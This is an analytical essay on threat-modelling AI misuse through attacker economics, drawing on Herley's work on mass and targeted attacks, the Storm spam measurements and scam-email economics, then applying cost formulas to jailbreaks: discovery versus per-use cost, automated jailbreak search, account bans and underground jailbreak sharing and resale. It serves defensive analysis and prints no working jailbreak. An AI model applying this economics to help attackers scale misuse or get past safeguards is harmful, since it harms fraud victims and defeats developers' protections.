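# How the cost of automating attacks should shape threat models for AI misuse

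## Why a threat model for AI misuse needs the attacker's costs

Misuse of an AI model means using it deliberately to do harm. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, gives examples that include developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and generating child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of real people. Some of this already happens. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get past the safeguards of AI models, and describes Russian cybercriminals who have done the same for hacking. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that reduce the skill an attack takes, according to a press release for the International AI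 Safety Report 2026 carried by the news agency AAP.

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what it costs them. Plenty of attacks work but are almost never used, so a demonstration that an attack works doesn't show that anyone will run it. The costs are easy to leave out when such a demonstration seems like enough evidence. NIST makes a related point about AI, that misuse risk comes partly from attackers' motivations, resources and constraints and not from the model alone.

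### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop harmful use of a model. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Many also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and some review past use for suspicious patterns and ban the accounts behind them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop attackers who have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep attackers from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear. The institute also advises developers to name the attackers they have in mind when they write down what their safeguards must achieve.

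Safeguards also burden honest users, because classifiers are imperfect and sometimes block harmless requests. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks unlock only a single behaviour. A person can reuse a universal jailbreak for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, though sources define the term differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one tested domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, uses the word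 for added text that works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains.

Universal jailbreaks matter most for a threat model, and nobody should assume that a given model lacks one. The UK AI Security Institute had found one for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). With these jailbreaks, it got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

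### The attacker who tries everything

Computer security has long used a threat model with two people. Alice has something to protect, and Mallory has a list of Q attacks and wants to get in. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2014) explains the logic in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Blocking all Q attacks is sufficient to keep Alice safe. It is also necessary if Mallory keeps trying until an attack works or the list runs out, since one gap is enough. The model leaves out the value of Alice's property, the cost of an attack, and how Mallory came to pick Alice.

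If an AI developer takes Alice's place and jailbreaks replace the Q attacks, the developer fails unless it blocks every jailbreak. In June 2026, the US government came close to treating this requirement as policy. It placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after the model's release, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

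CNAS, writing before the controls ended, described the severity of the jailbreak as contested. Anthropic reported afterwards that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. It also reported that every other model it tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if it is right, an attacker whom Fable 5 had refused could have got the same help elsewhere, and taking the model offline denied that attacker very little.

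The worst-case model is flawed because it doesn't account for how much effort an attack takes. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If so, every release fails equally under the worst-case model, whether the remaining jailbreak takes ten minutes or ten months to find.

### Too few attackers to go round

Herley's main objection to the worst-case model is that it can describe some people's situation but not everyone's, because there are too few attackers. He assumes two billion internet users, and for the model to hold for all of them, each would need a personal attacker who never gives up. Even if there were two million attackers, which would make cybercriminals about a third as common as software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

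Applied to everyone, the model also has consequences few people would accept. If anything short of a complete defence is worthless, almost every individual security measure has no benefit. The model gives no basis for ranking threats, even for claiming that keystroke-recording software is a bigger danger than a stranger looking over your shoulder. It also cannot explain how most people can ignore most security advice and mostly come to no regular harm.

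Herley grants that hardly anyone holds the strict version. Practitioners soften it, for instance with the textbook rule that protection should match the value of the thing protected. He objects that the softened version still doesn't tell anyone which attacks to neglect. In the preprint version, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, he calls the worst-case model appropriate for high-assurance settings but objects to using it for mass crime.

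Only part of this carries over to AI, because misuse of a model involves two kinds of defender: the developer, and the people and organisations that a jailbroken model could help someone to harm. There are few leading developers and a great many people who might try to break their safeguards, so developers lack the protection in numbers that ordinary internet users have. Each developer is an Alice facing many Mallorys, which fits the UK institute's record of breaking every system. The second group, such as bank customers, hospitals and anyone with photographs online, numbers in the billions, so Herley's arithmetic holds for them. A threat modeller can therefore assume that somebody will find a jailbreak without assuming that everyone it could be used against will be harmed. Whether a jailbreak leads to harm depends mostly on the attacker's costs.

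### Attacks that have to pay

For attackers who want money, Herley replaces the Mallory who never gives up with one who has to make a profit. (Some attackers want something else, and he leaves them out of the analysis.) An attack continues only as long as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain from an attack and C is its cost. The average runs over all attacks, including those that fail, and this changes the result more than one might expect. Take an invented case in which each attempt costs $2 and one target in a hundred pays out $150. The successes look lucrative. But the average gain is $1.50, so the attacker loses 50 cents per attempt and sooner or later stops.

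C includes the costs of finding targets worth attacking and turning access into money, as well as the cost of breaking in. Finding targets is hard because nobody can see from outside who will fall for a trick and also has money to lose. Herley uses stolen bank passwords to illustrate the difficulty of turning access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so the thief needs a "money mule", a person (often unwitting) who receives the reversible transfer and sends the money on by an irreversible route. A mule can be used only once or twice before transactions start to bounce. Passwords are easy to steal in bulk, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can take.

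The worst-case model would be right if the gain were infinite or the cost were zero, because the inequality would then constrain no attacker and Alice could neglect no attack. Infinite gains don't exist. Zero cost is easier to believe, particularly for AI, where a single request may cost a few cents. Writing about spam, Herley replies that if attacks were free, attackers would hit every target all the time, and the puzzle would be why there is so little spam. He thinks cost is the main thing that limits attackers. The same caution applies to AI because, as NIST points out, a harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and the model may help with only some of them. Making one task nearly free lowers C, but brings it close to zero only if the other tasks already cost little.

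Some direct evidence suggests that attackers economise on effort. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue that building a working attack on a software flaw has a large fixed cost, so a mass attacker should use only one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on two million attack signatures matched these predictions. The data concern mass attacks on conventional software, and AI may well reduce the fixed cost that drives the result. Still, the findings fit poorly with the assumption behind much security spending, that an attacker may exploit every weakness present.

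### Scalable and targeted attacks

Whether an attack pays depends heavily on what happens to its cost as the number of targets grows. Write C(N) for the total cost of attacking N targets. In a scalable attack, doubling the targets adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

Once the infrastructure for phishing is in place, for example, sending ten million emails takes negligibly more time and money than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

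In a targeted attack each target needs separate effort, so cost grows in step with their number:

C(N) ∝ N

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing a bank password from the name of the customer's dog. This will work now and then, but the attacker has to find out each dog's name, and doing that for a million customers costs far more than the information is worth.

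Most real attacks have a bit of both, which a simple formula makes visible. Let F be the set-up cost and c the cost of each further target, so that C(N) = F + cN. With made-up figures for phishing, say F = $1,000 and c = a thousandth of a cent, five million emails cost $1,050 and ten million cost $1,100. With F = $1,000 and c = $5 for researching a dog, a million customers cost about $5 million and two million cost about $10 million. The set-up cost is the same in both cases and hardly matters in the second. (It does matter for small numbers. Going from one dog to two raises the bill from $1,005 to $1,010, so an attack with a large F looks scalable until the attacker tries to scale it.)

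Herley (2010) argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that an attacker who spends effort on each person has to pick people worth more than average, and has to be able to spot them, because attacking anyone else wastes time. Herley uses this to explain why most users never experience most kinds of attack. It also suggests looking for changes brought by AI first in whatever lowers c, the attacker's cost per person.

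### Does a hard jailbreak make misuse rare?

Suppose finding a jailbreak for a well-defended model takes human skill and nobody can fully automate the search. This is at least partly realistic. The UK AI Security Institute needed over seven hours of expert work to break one such system and expected a novice to take far longer. One might conclude that misuse will look like the dog's-name attack, with a few skilled people going after a few valuable targets.

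That conclusion treats the skilled work as part of c, which the attacker must repeat for each target, but it may belong in F. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and uses it for one request, that request takes seven hours of work. Spread over ten thousand requests, the same work comes to about two and a half seconds each. Other people can use the jailbreak too, and a jailbreak that is very hard to find can be trivial to use. Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with separate scores for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique and how much effort and skill it takes to use once known. CNAS wants governments to assess a jailbreak's "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it, on a range from one sophisticated team to anyone who can read an openly published prompt.

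Developers, however, fix the weaknesses they learn about. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Herley observes that mass attacks are conspicuous and alert defenders, and a jailbreak used by thousands of people is presumably easier to notice than one that a single person keeps private. But fixing one model may only send attackers to another, since Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold.

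A jailbreak that takes skill and resists automation may keep misuse rare and targeted, or one skilled person may make misuse possible for many others. To find out which, a threat modeller measures the cost of finding the jailbreak separately from the cost of using it, adds the remaining cost of attacking each target, and checks whether a cheaper model would have served the attacker just as well. The modeller then asks which attackers would give up at that cost, calculates the figures for a concrete case, and chooses defences by how much they add to the attacker's costs.

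## What spam and phishing teach about mass and targeted attacks

A targeted attacker can reach perhaps a few hundred people for the price of a mass mailing to millions, and so has to gain far more from each of them. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives a formula for how much more. Researchers had measured a real spam campaign not long before, and their figures can be used in the formula.

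### How much better a targeted attack has to be

An attacker's reward depends on the number of targets N, the yield Y (the share of attacked targets from which the attacker gains something) and the average value V of a success:

R(N) = N·Y·V

With invented numbers, a thousand targets at a yield of 2% and $50 per success bring in $1,000.

Herley compares two attackers. Carl runs a scalable attack and Klara a targeted one. Suppose they spend the same amount. Carl reaches Ns people and Klara reaches Nn, a much smaller number. Klara earns at least as much as Carl if

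Nn·Yn·Vn ≥ Ns·Ys·Vs

and dividing both sides by Nn·Ys·Vn gives

Yn/Ys ≥ (Ns/Nn)·(Vs/Vn)

The left side is how many times higher Klara's yield is than Carl's. The right side is how many times more people Carl reaches, divided by how many times more each of Klara's victims is worth. If Carl reaches 10,000 times as many people and Klara's victims are worth 1,000 times as much, Klara needs ten times Carl's yield. If the victims are worth the same, she needs 10,000 times his yield, which is impossible if Carl succeeds with more than one target in 10,000, because her yield would have to exceed 100%.

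This is a stricter test than the profit condition, because Klara might make a profit and still earn less than Carl. Herley's advice to her, as Threatpost reported it, is to change tactics if she can't match the scalable attack, which assumes she could do what Carl does. An attacker who is persuasive but has no network of hijacked computers may continue with a modestly profitable targeted attack, so failing the test makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

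### What one spam campaign earned

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, and the hardest figure for outsiders to learn is how many recipients buy something. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Spamalytics* that "the best way to measure spam is to be a spammer", and did so by altering spam that criminals were already sending.

The researchers used Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers controlled by a criminal operator. A few master servers issued commands, "worker" machines sent the emails, and "proxy" machines passed messages between the two. Any infected computer reachable from the internet could become a proxy, so the researchers infected eight of their own machines in a controlled environment and let workers connect to them. Each batch of work that came through contained an email template and a list of addresses. The researchers changed the links in the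 template so that anyone who clicked landed on their imitation of the advertised website. The imitation pharmacy looked real but collected no names or card numbers, and the order failed when a visitor tried to pay.

They also added their own test addresses to the lists to see what spam filters caught. They deleted those addresses from the reports the workers sent back so that Storm's operators wouldn't notice.

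The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days, with these losses along the way:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the lists | 347,590,389 | |
| Emails that a receiving mail server accepted | about 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

Filters then removed some of the spam emails that the mail servers had accepted. The share they removed depended on each recipient's software, so there is no reliable figure for how many emails reached an inbox.

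Twenty-eight sales is one for every 12.4 million addresses. The average order was just under $100, and together the orders would have come to $2,731.88. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of Storm's workers, so the whole botnet might have brought in about $9,500 a day, or $3.5 million a year, but that estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from only 28 sales.

CircleID (2008) concluded that one sale in twelve million emails seems to be enough to keep the spam economy going. Whether it is enough depends on who pays for the sending. Kanich and colleagues quote a retail price of just under $80 per million emails. At $80, hiring Storm for this campaign would have cost about $27,800, ten times what the campaign took in, and someone selling for a pharmacy on commission would have kept only 40 to 50% of the takings. The most likely explanation is that Storm's operators had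 a stake in the pharmacy business and sent the mail at their own, much lower cost, though the sales figures can't confirm this.

Spammers' income is also a poor guide to the damage they do. Justin Rao and David Reiley, in *The Economics of Spam* (2012), estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, or roughly $100 of harm for every dollar earned. Herley cites a lower estimate of spammers' revenue, tens of millions of dollars a year, which would make the ratio higher. A threat modeller can use the attacker's gain to predict whether an attack will happen, but has to estimate the harm separately.

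### How little a mass attacker can spend on each person

Herley rounds the Storm campaign to 350 million emails and $2,800 in revenue. He assumes that it broke even, so Carl, the mass attacker, also spent $2,800. Klara, the targeted attacker, has the same budget and spends one hour on each target at the US minimum wage of $7.25. She can reach 386 people, while Carl reaches about 907,000 times as many.

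Klara's position is bad but not hopeless. If each success brings her $100, as each sale did for Carl, she needs 28 successes from 386 people, a yield of about 7%. A persuasive person with an hour for each target might manage that. Herley concedes that this is possible when mass attacks have yields as low as spam's.

The targeted attack's advantage disappears when the mass attack works better. In another Storm campaign, which used fake greeting cards to spread malicious software, about one address in 260,000 led to an infection. At that rate, 350 million emails infect about 1,330 computers, more than Klara could infect with 386 targets even if she never failed.

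Herley's evidence for how much personal attention raises the yield is an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues, in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. That increase is far smaller than the gap of hundreds of thousands, but the experiment doesn't show that an hour of attention would multiply spam's yield by only 4.5. An attack that already fools 16% of people can improve by a factor of about six at most, whereas one that succeeds once in 12 million has far more room to improve.

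Carl might also want to personalise his emails. It pays if the extra cost per message is less than the extra reward per message. Carl's emails earn $2,800 / 350 million = $0.000008 each. Raising the yield 4.5 times adds 3.5 times that amount, so personalising pays only if it costs less than

3.5 × $0.000008 = $0.000028

per message. (Slides on *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker* put the limit at $0.00002, which leads to the same conclusion.) At the minimum wage, $0.000028 buys about 14 milliseconds of work. Even if personalising made each email a thousand times as effective, Carl could spend no more than 0.8 cents on it, or four seconds. A scalable attack therefore has to be entirely automatic.

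The limit is so tight because Carl pays for every address on the list, including the 99.997% whose owners never visit the site. He could spend far more per person if he gave personal attention only to people who had already clicked. The campaign earned about 26 cents per visitor. If personal attention made visitors 4.5 times as likely to buy, Carl could afford to spend 91 cents on each of them, enough for about seven and a half minutes of minimum-wage work. An attack can therefore start as a mass mailing and then target the people who respond, as some of the best-known scams do.

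### Value that is concentrated and visible

If Klara can't get a higher yield than Carl, she needs victims who are worth more than his. That requires value to be concentrated in a few people, and she has to be able to tell who they are.

Suppose an attacker could extract $50,000 from each of ten residents of a town of 1,000 and $100 from each of the others, an average of $599. If Klara, a targeted attacker, can recognise the ten, her victims are worth 83 times the average, and the advantage in yield she needs over a mass attacker is 83 times smaller. If she can't recognise them, she picks at random and averages $599 per success, as a mass attacker does. She does no better if she can see what everyone is worth but the value is spread evenly, because no resident is worth more than another. Herley treats the two cases as equally bad for her.

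Wealth and fame tend to follow long-tailed distributions, in which a few people have an enormous amount and most have little. Herley states that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. That figure seems surprisingly low, but the argument depends only on such people being a small minority. Klara ignores everyone else because attacking them would lower her average return.

It is harder to see which targets would be profitable. The richest people in the world are well known, but Herley points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that attacking people on the Forbes list does not guarantee a profit. The attacker also has to be able to get the money out.

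Klara also has a reason to avoid whatever Carl attacks, because mass attacks lower the price of stolen goods. When there are more stolen bank passwords than anyone can cash in, each password is worth less, and large botnets lower the price of hijacked computers in the same way. Herley cites a market that paid $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, which is at most 18 cents each. Carl can respond to falling prices by attacking more people at almost no extra cost, while each hour of Klara's work still costs her $7.25.

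### How many targets are worth attacking

The comparison between Carl and Klara treats yield as given. In 2012 Herley went a step further and modelled how an attacker decides whom to attack. Of N people, a fraction d are viable targets. Attacking a viable target brings a net profit G, and attacking anyone else loses the cost C. An attacker who attacks everybody makes money if the profit from the viable targets exceeds the losses on the rest:

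d·G > (1 − d)·C

which rearranges to

d > C/(G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, an attacker breaks even when G, the gain from a successful attack minus the cost of that attack, is 99 times the cost of a failed one.

We can test the formula on the Storm campaign. At the retail price, an email costs $0.00008, and a sale is worth about $100 (ignoring the pharmacy's share), so the campaign needed at least one buyer per 1.25 million addresses to break even. It found one per 12.4 million, the same tenfold shortfall that the $27,800 bill gives. A cost of less than a hundredth of a cent per email can therefore decide whether an attack is profitable.

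When attacking everyone loses money, the attacker has to choose. Suppose the attacker can give each person a score for how promising they look, based on address, job or anything else that shows, and attacks everybody above some cut-off. Let t be the share of viable targets above the cut-off and f the share of non-viable people above it. The expected profit is

N·(d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C)

Lowering the cut-off brings in more viable targets, but also more duds. The best place to stop is where the last people added only just pay for themselves. At that point, their score has to be more common among viable targets than among everyone else by a factor of

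((1 − d)/d)·(C/G)

Halving the density of viable targets roughly doubles this factor, so the attacker raises the cut-off and passes over more of the viable targets that remain. A fall in density therefore reduces the number of victims both by shrinking the pool and by making the attacker more selective.

Herley illustrates this with an attacker who, given one viable and one non-viable person at random, scores the viable one higher 90% of the time. Suppose the attacker gains nine times as much from attacking a viable target as they lose from attacking a non-viable one. The best strategy then catches 81.8% of viable targets when one person in ten is viable, but 34% when one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in the number of viable targets therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

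The effect grows as viable targets get rarer. If G is 100 times C and one person in 100,000 is viable, the factor is about 1,000 and the same attacker catches only 0.19% of the viable targets. If one in a million is viable, the factor is 10,000 and the share drops to about 0.0015%. Both shares assume the bell-shaped distribution of scores that Herley uses. The number of victims falls about a thousandfold, because the share caught falls more than a hundredfold and the pool of viable targets shrinks tenfold.

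The thousandfold cut is less dramatic in absolute terms. In a population of 200 million, a density of one in 100,000 means 2,000 viable targets, of whom the attacker finds about four. At one in a million, the attacker can expect to find practically none. Because the attacker already missed nearly all viable targets at the higher density, the lower density adds little protection.

The result also depends heavily on how well the attacker spots victims. If the attacker ranks 99% of pairs correctly instead of 90%, the number of victims at a density of one in 100,000 rises from about four to about 640. The tenfold fall in density then cuts the number of victims only about 26-fold.

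Herley doubts that anyone could be that accurate about such rare targets. An attacker needs examples, possibly hundreds, to learn to recognise viable targets, but can get them only by finding victims, which is the original problem. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, the attacker needs signs that are 500 times as common among viable targets as among others. By comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it, even though doctors have had decades of data and no reason to hide it from each other.

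An attacker can also run out of money before a profitable strategy pays off. Suppose each attempt costs $20, one in a thousand succeeds, and the payoff makes this profitable on average. Someone who starts with $10,000 can afford 500 attempts and has about a 60% chance that all of them fail. Herley argues that attackers with limited budgets will therefore stick to the surest targets, even when a bolder strategy would earn more in the long run. Attackers also can't tell whether they are unlucky or their plan is bad. An attacker who overestimates the density of viable targets tenfold and the gain from each success fivefold, and who assumes 99% accuracy in identifying targets when it is really 90%, earns about 1/6,900 of what they planned.

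An attacker gains less from many small groups of vulnerable people than from one large group. When Herley splits a pool of viable targets into 20 groups, each open to a different attack, the share who become victims falls from 34% to about 2%, even though the number of vulnerable people stays the same.

### Why scam emails are implausible on purpose

Many people have received an email from a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of Nigeria, and the story is widely known to be a fraud. In a collection of such emails that Herley examined, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. The scammers write inventively in a second language and lie about nearly everything else, so stupidity is a poor explanation for their choice of country.

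Herley argues that an absurd email filters out people who would waste the scammer's time. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to write back to those who reply, perhaps for weeks, and many of them will see through the story or refuse to pay at the last moment. An absurd email puts these false positives off at the start, and those who still answer are the most gullible.

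Suppose, with invented figures, that corresponding with each person who replies costs the scammer $20 in time and that each victim pays $2,000. A believable email draws 10,000 replies, of which 40 end in payment, so it brings in $80,000 and costs $200,000. An absurd email draws 500 replies, of which 20 end in payment, so it brings in $40,000 and costs $10,000. The scammer loses $120,000 on the believable email but makes $30,000 on the absurd one, despite getting half as many victims.

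The explanation fits the wording of the emails, but Herley doesn't test it by sending different versions and comparing the profits. Scammers may copy one another's scripts without having worked any of this out, although copying would also tend to spread profitable scripts. The argument does establish that response rate is a bad measure of a scam's danger when following up is expensive. It also explains why "scambaiters", people who waste scammers' time for sport, do some good, since each of them looks like a promising victim and costs the scammer $20.

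### When these results apply to AI misuse

All of these results assume that the attacker wants money. Plenty of people who misuse AI do, and the formulas apply with little change to someone using a model to run a romance scam or a phishing operation. They fail for someone who wants to make fake intimate images of a former partner. That attacker has already chosen the target, so the density of viable targets, the visibility of value and the difficulty of turning access into cash offer no protection. Herley describes attackers who spent several hours breaking into the journalist Matt Honan's accounts and wiped several devices. The attack would have disappointed anyone trying to make money from it, but Honan still lost his digital life. For terrorists, a single success may be the whole aim, so an average over many attempts is of little use to a threat modeller. Their budgets and skills still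 limit them, so a threat model can still use the cost of an attack even when it can't use the profit.

The results also depend on costs not being negligible. As C approaches zero, so does C/(G + C), and the attacker might as well attack everyone. In the 2012 paper, Herley gives spam as an example where the cost is close to zero. This seems to conflict with his later insistence that even spam has costs that matter, but both can be true, because a cost that is negligible for one email can decide whether sending 350 million is worthwhile. The same applies to AI. A model request that costs a tenth of a cent is about 36 times what Carl could afford to spend on personalising an email, but the same price hardly matters in an attack that needs only a hundred requests.

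AI most weakens the assumption that effort per target stays expensive. Klara reaches 386 people because an hour of her time costs $7.25. If software did the same work for one cent, her $2,800 would reach 280,000 people, and at $100 per success she would need to fool one in 10,000 instead of one in 14. She would no longer have to know who was rich. The scammer would also have much less reason to sort people with an absurd email. If a correspondence cost 20 cents instead of $20 and a victim were still worth a net $2,000, answering everybody would break even if about 0.01% of them were potential victims, instead of about 1%.

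Cheaper attacks can also make it profitable to go after targets that attackers used to ignore. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarises a model by Carlini and colleagues (2025) in which the value of attacking a piece of software is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it. If each victim brings in $10 and the flaw and code cost $50,000, only software with at least 5,000 potential victims is worth attacking. At $500, fifty victims are enough, and thousands of niche programs that were safe because they were obscure become worth attacking. AI lowers a fixed cost that the attacker pays once per program, not once per victim, so attacks can spread to small groups of users even if the attacker treats each user the same way as before.

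How far the cost per target falls depends on which parts of the work AI automates. If Klara spends ten minutes of her hour on research and fifty on persuading the victim and moving the money, automating the research saves her only a sixth of her time, and her reach grows from 386 people to about 460. To reach hundreds of thousands, she also has to automate the persuasion and the money transfers, but a model that writes good emails doesn't increase the supply of money mules.

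A targeted attacker who automates everything becomes a mass attacker. Others can buy the same software, the extra supply of stolen access drives down its price, and an attack on hundreds of thousands of people is hard to hide. Herley's account of mass attacks therefore suggests that profits from automated targeting would shrink over time. It gives no reason to expect the harm to shrink as fast, because mass attackers respond to falling prices by attacking more people.

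## Separating the cost of finding a jailbreak from the cost of using it

An attacker who wants a well-defended model to take over Klara's hour of work must first get past the model's safeguards. Even if that takes an expert, the attack may still scale, because the skill needed to find a jailbreak doesn't determine how the total cost grows with the number of requests.

### Finding a jailbreak once or every time

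Let N be the number of harmful requests an attacker makes. (These are requests, not targets, since one target may take several requests.) For a reusable jailbreak the total cost is

C(N) = F + c·N

where F is the discovery cost and c the cost per use. If the attacker needs a new jailbreak for every request, and each takes h hours from someone whose time costs w an hour, the total is

C(N) = N·(h·w + c)

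Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and takes ten hours to find a reusable jailbreak, so F = $1,000. Ignoring c, that is 10 cents a request over 10,000 requests. If each request instead needs a new jailbreak that takes an hour to find, each costs $100 at any volume, and 10,000 requests cost $1 million and take one person about five years. The reusable jailbreak took ten times as long to find, but it is cheaper for anyone who wants to make more than ten requests. A safeguard test that reports only how many hours an expert needed therefore omits whether the expert would have to repeat that work for each new request.

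If a reusable jailbreak has a useful life of L requests before the developer blocks it, discovery adds F/L to the cost of each. When the developer blocks the $1,000 jailbreak after ten requests, each has cost $100, exactly as if the expert had spent a fresh hour on every one. An attacker who keeps replacing blocked jailbreaks pays, in the long run, about

C(N) ≈ N·(F/L + c)

With L = 1, this is the formula for a jailbreak that has to be remade each time.

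The formula assumes that a replacement costs as much as the original, which probably overstates the attacker's costs. Timm and colleagues expected widely circulated prompts to work poorly if copied word for word, because developers patch them, so they mostly wrote new versions using the same mechanisms. Suppose a jailbreak lasts 1,000 requests and adapting it after each fix costs $200. An attacker making 10,000 requests then pays $1,000 once for the original and $200 for each of nine adaptations, or 28 cents a request. Starting from scratch every time would cost $1 a request.

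### What each use costs

The cost per use includes the model's fees and any accounts the attacker loses. If an account costs a and the developer bans it after b requests, lost accounts add a/b to each request. Writing m for the model's fee,

c = m + a/b

In a hypothetical case, each request carries a fee of 2 cents, an account costs $20, and the provider bans each account after 50 requests. Replacing banned accounts adds 40 cents per request, so the cost per request, c, is 42 cents. Ten thousand requests then cost $5,200: $1,000 for discovery, $200 in fees and $4,000 for 200 accounts. Halving the discovery cost would save this attacker $500, whereas a ban after five requests instead of 50 would add $36,000.

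The proportions are reversed for someone who needs ten requests, who would still spend $1,000 on discovery but only about $20 on one account and the fees. A high discovery cost therefore does most to deter people who want a little help and have to find the jailbreak themselves, while account losses do most to deter mass misuse. But accounts may be cheap. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a reseller that advertised low prices made possible by free credits for cloud accounts.

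Jailbreaks also sometimes fail. If one works with probability s on each attempt, an attacker needs 1/s attempts on average to get a useful answer, which raises the cost per use from c to c/s. At a 75% success rate, a cost of 42 cents rises to 56 cents. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but a jailbreak that fails on a request may well keep failing on it.

### Four cases

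Either a person or a machine can find a jailbreak, and the jailbreak may be reusable or work for only one request, which gives four combinations. The table shows only the cost of finding the jailbreak, assuming nobody blocks it. The figures for machine search are invented: $50 of computing to find a reusable jailbreak, or 50 cents to find one that works for a single request.

| Jailbreak | 10 requests | 10,000 requests | Scale of misuse it allows |
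|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, reusable | $1,000 | $1,000 | Mass misuse until the developer blocks it |
| Found by hand, new for each request | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | A few requests of high value |
| Found by machine, reusable | $50 | $50 | Mass misuse that can survive repeated blocking |
| Found by machine, new for each request | $5 | $5,000 | As much as the computing budget covers |

If an expert has to make a new jailbreak for every request, mass misuse isn't feasible, because one expert working full time can handle only about 2,000 requests a year. But a group that needs only 20 answers can buy them for $2,000. Needing a new jailbreak each time therefore protects the public much better from large-scale fraud than from an attacker who needs only a little help to cause severe harm.

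When a machine finds single-use jailbreaks, doubling the requests doubles the bill, so the attack doesn't count as scalable. It can still support a lot of misuse, because 50 cents per request is a low price for many purposes. It is cheaper than the expert's reusable jailbreak up to 2,000 requests and more expensive after that. An attack that depends on human skill can therefore scale better than a fully automatic one. A similar problem arose in real testing by Timm and colleagues, who left out methods that search for a jailbreak by repeatedly querying the target model. They explain that such a search is affordable for a handful of prompts but would have cost too much across their whole test.

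An automated tool that finds reusable jailbreaks is the worst case for a developer. If each jailbreak costs $50 to find and works for 1,000 requests before it is blocked, constant blocking raises the attacker's cost by only 5 cents a request. The toolkit that Timm and colleagues built found universal jailbreaks for about $58 each in the weakest model they tested. It still took human skill to build, because the researchers had to assemble 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, before the random search could start. Once somebody has built such a tool, its users don't need the same skill, and the cost of the builder's labor stays fixed however often the tool is used.

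AI may also do more of the work of finding jailbreaks. The security company Group-IB cites a 2026 study in *Nature Communications* in which reasoning models got past other models' safeguards on their own with a 97% success rate. Threat modellers who assume that jailbreaks need an expert should recheck that assumption whenever better models come out.

### How other people get an expert's jailbreak

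A jailbreak is information, so copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone who receives a copy pays only c. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites earlier research that identified 131 communities on Reddit, Discord and similar platforms where people share jailbreaks.

Some skilled people share their work for free. One day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a member of a criminal forum claimed to have bypassed its restrictions on security topics and posted the complete jailbreak file with explanations, according to ZeroFox's *Flash Report*. ZeroFox doesn't report testing the file, and criminals exaggerate, so the post is weak evidence that the jailbreak worked but better evidence that people will publish such files for free. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined listings from three underground forums and found skilled users posting instructions for building AI tools without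 safeguards, for readers who didn't want to pay for the commercial ones.

Others sell access to the jailbreaks they find. Group-IB reports that services offering reusable jailbreaks cost $50 to $200 a month. At $100 a month, a seller who spent $1,000 on discovery needs ten subscribers to recover it in the first month. The jailbreak costs a subscriber 10 cents per request at 1,000 requests a month, or $10 per request at ten, which is a tenth of the cost of a fresh hour of expert work. Antipov (2026), in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (roughly, "Claude for some, an accomplice for others"), reports that a hacker turned a jailbreak of Claude into a commercial service for attacks. A service can also hide the jailbreak from its customers, which makes it harder for them to resell it or for a developer posing as a customer to study it.

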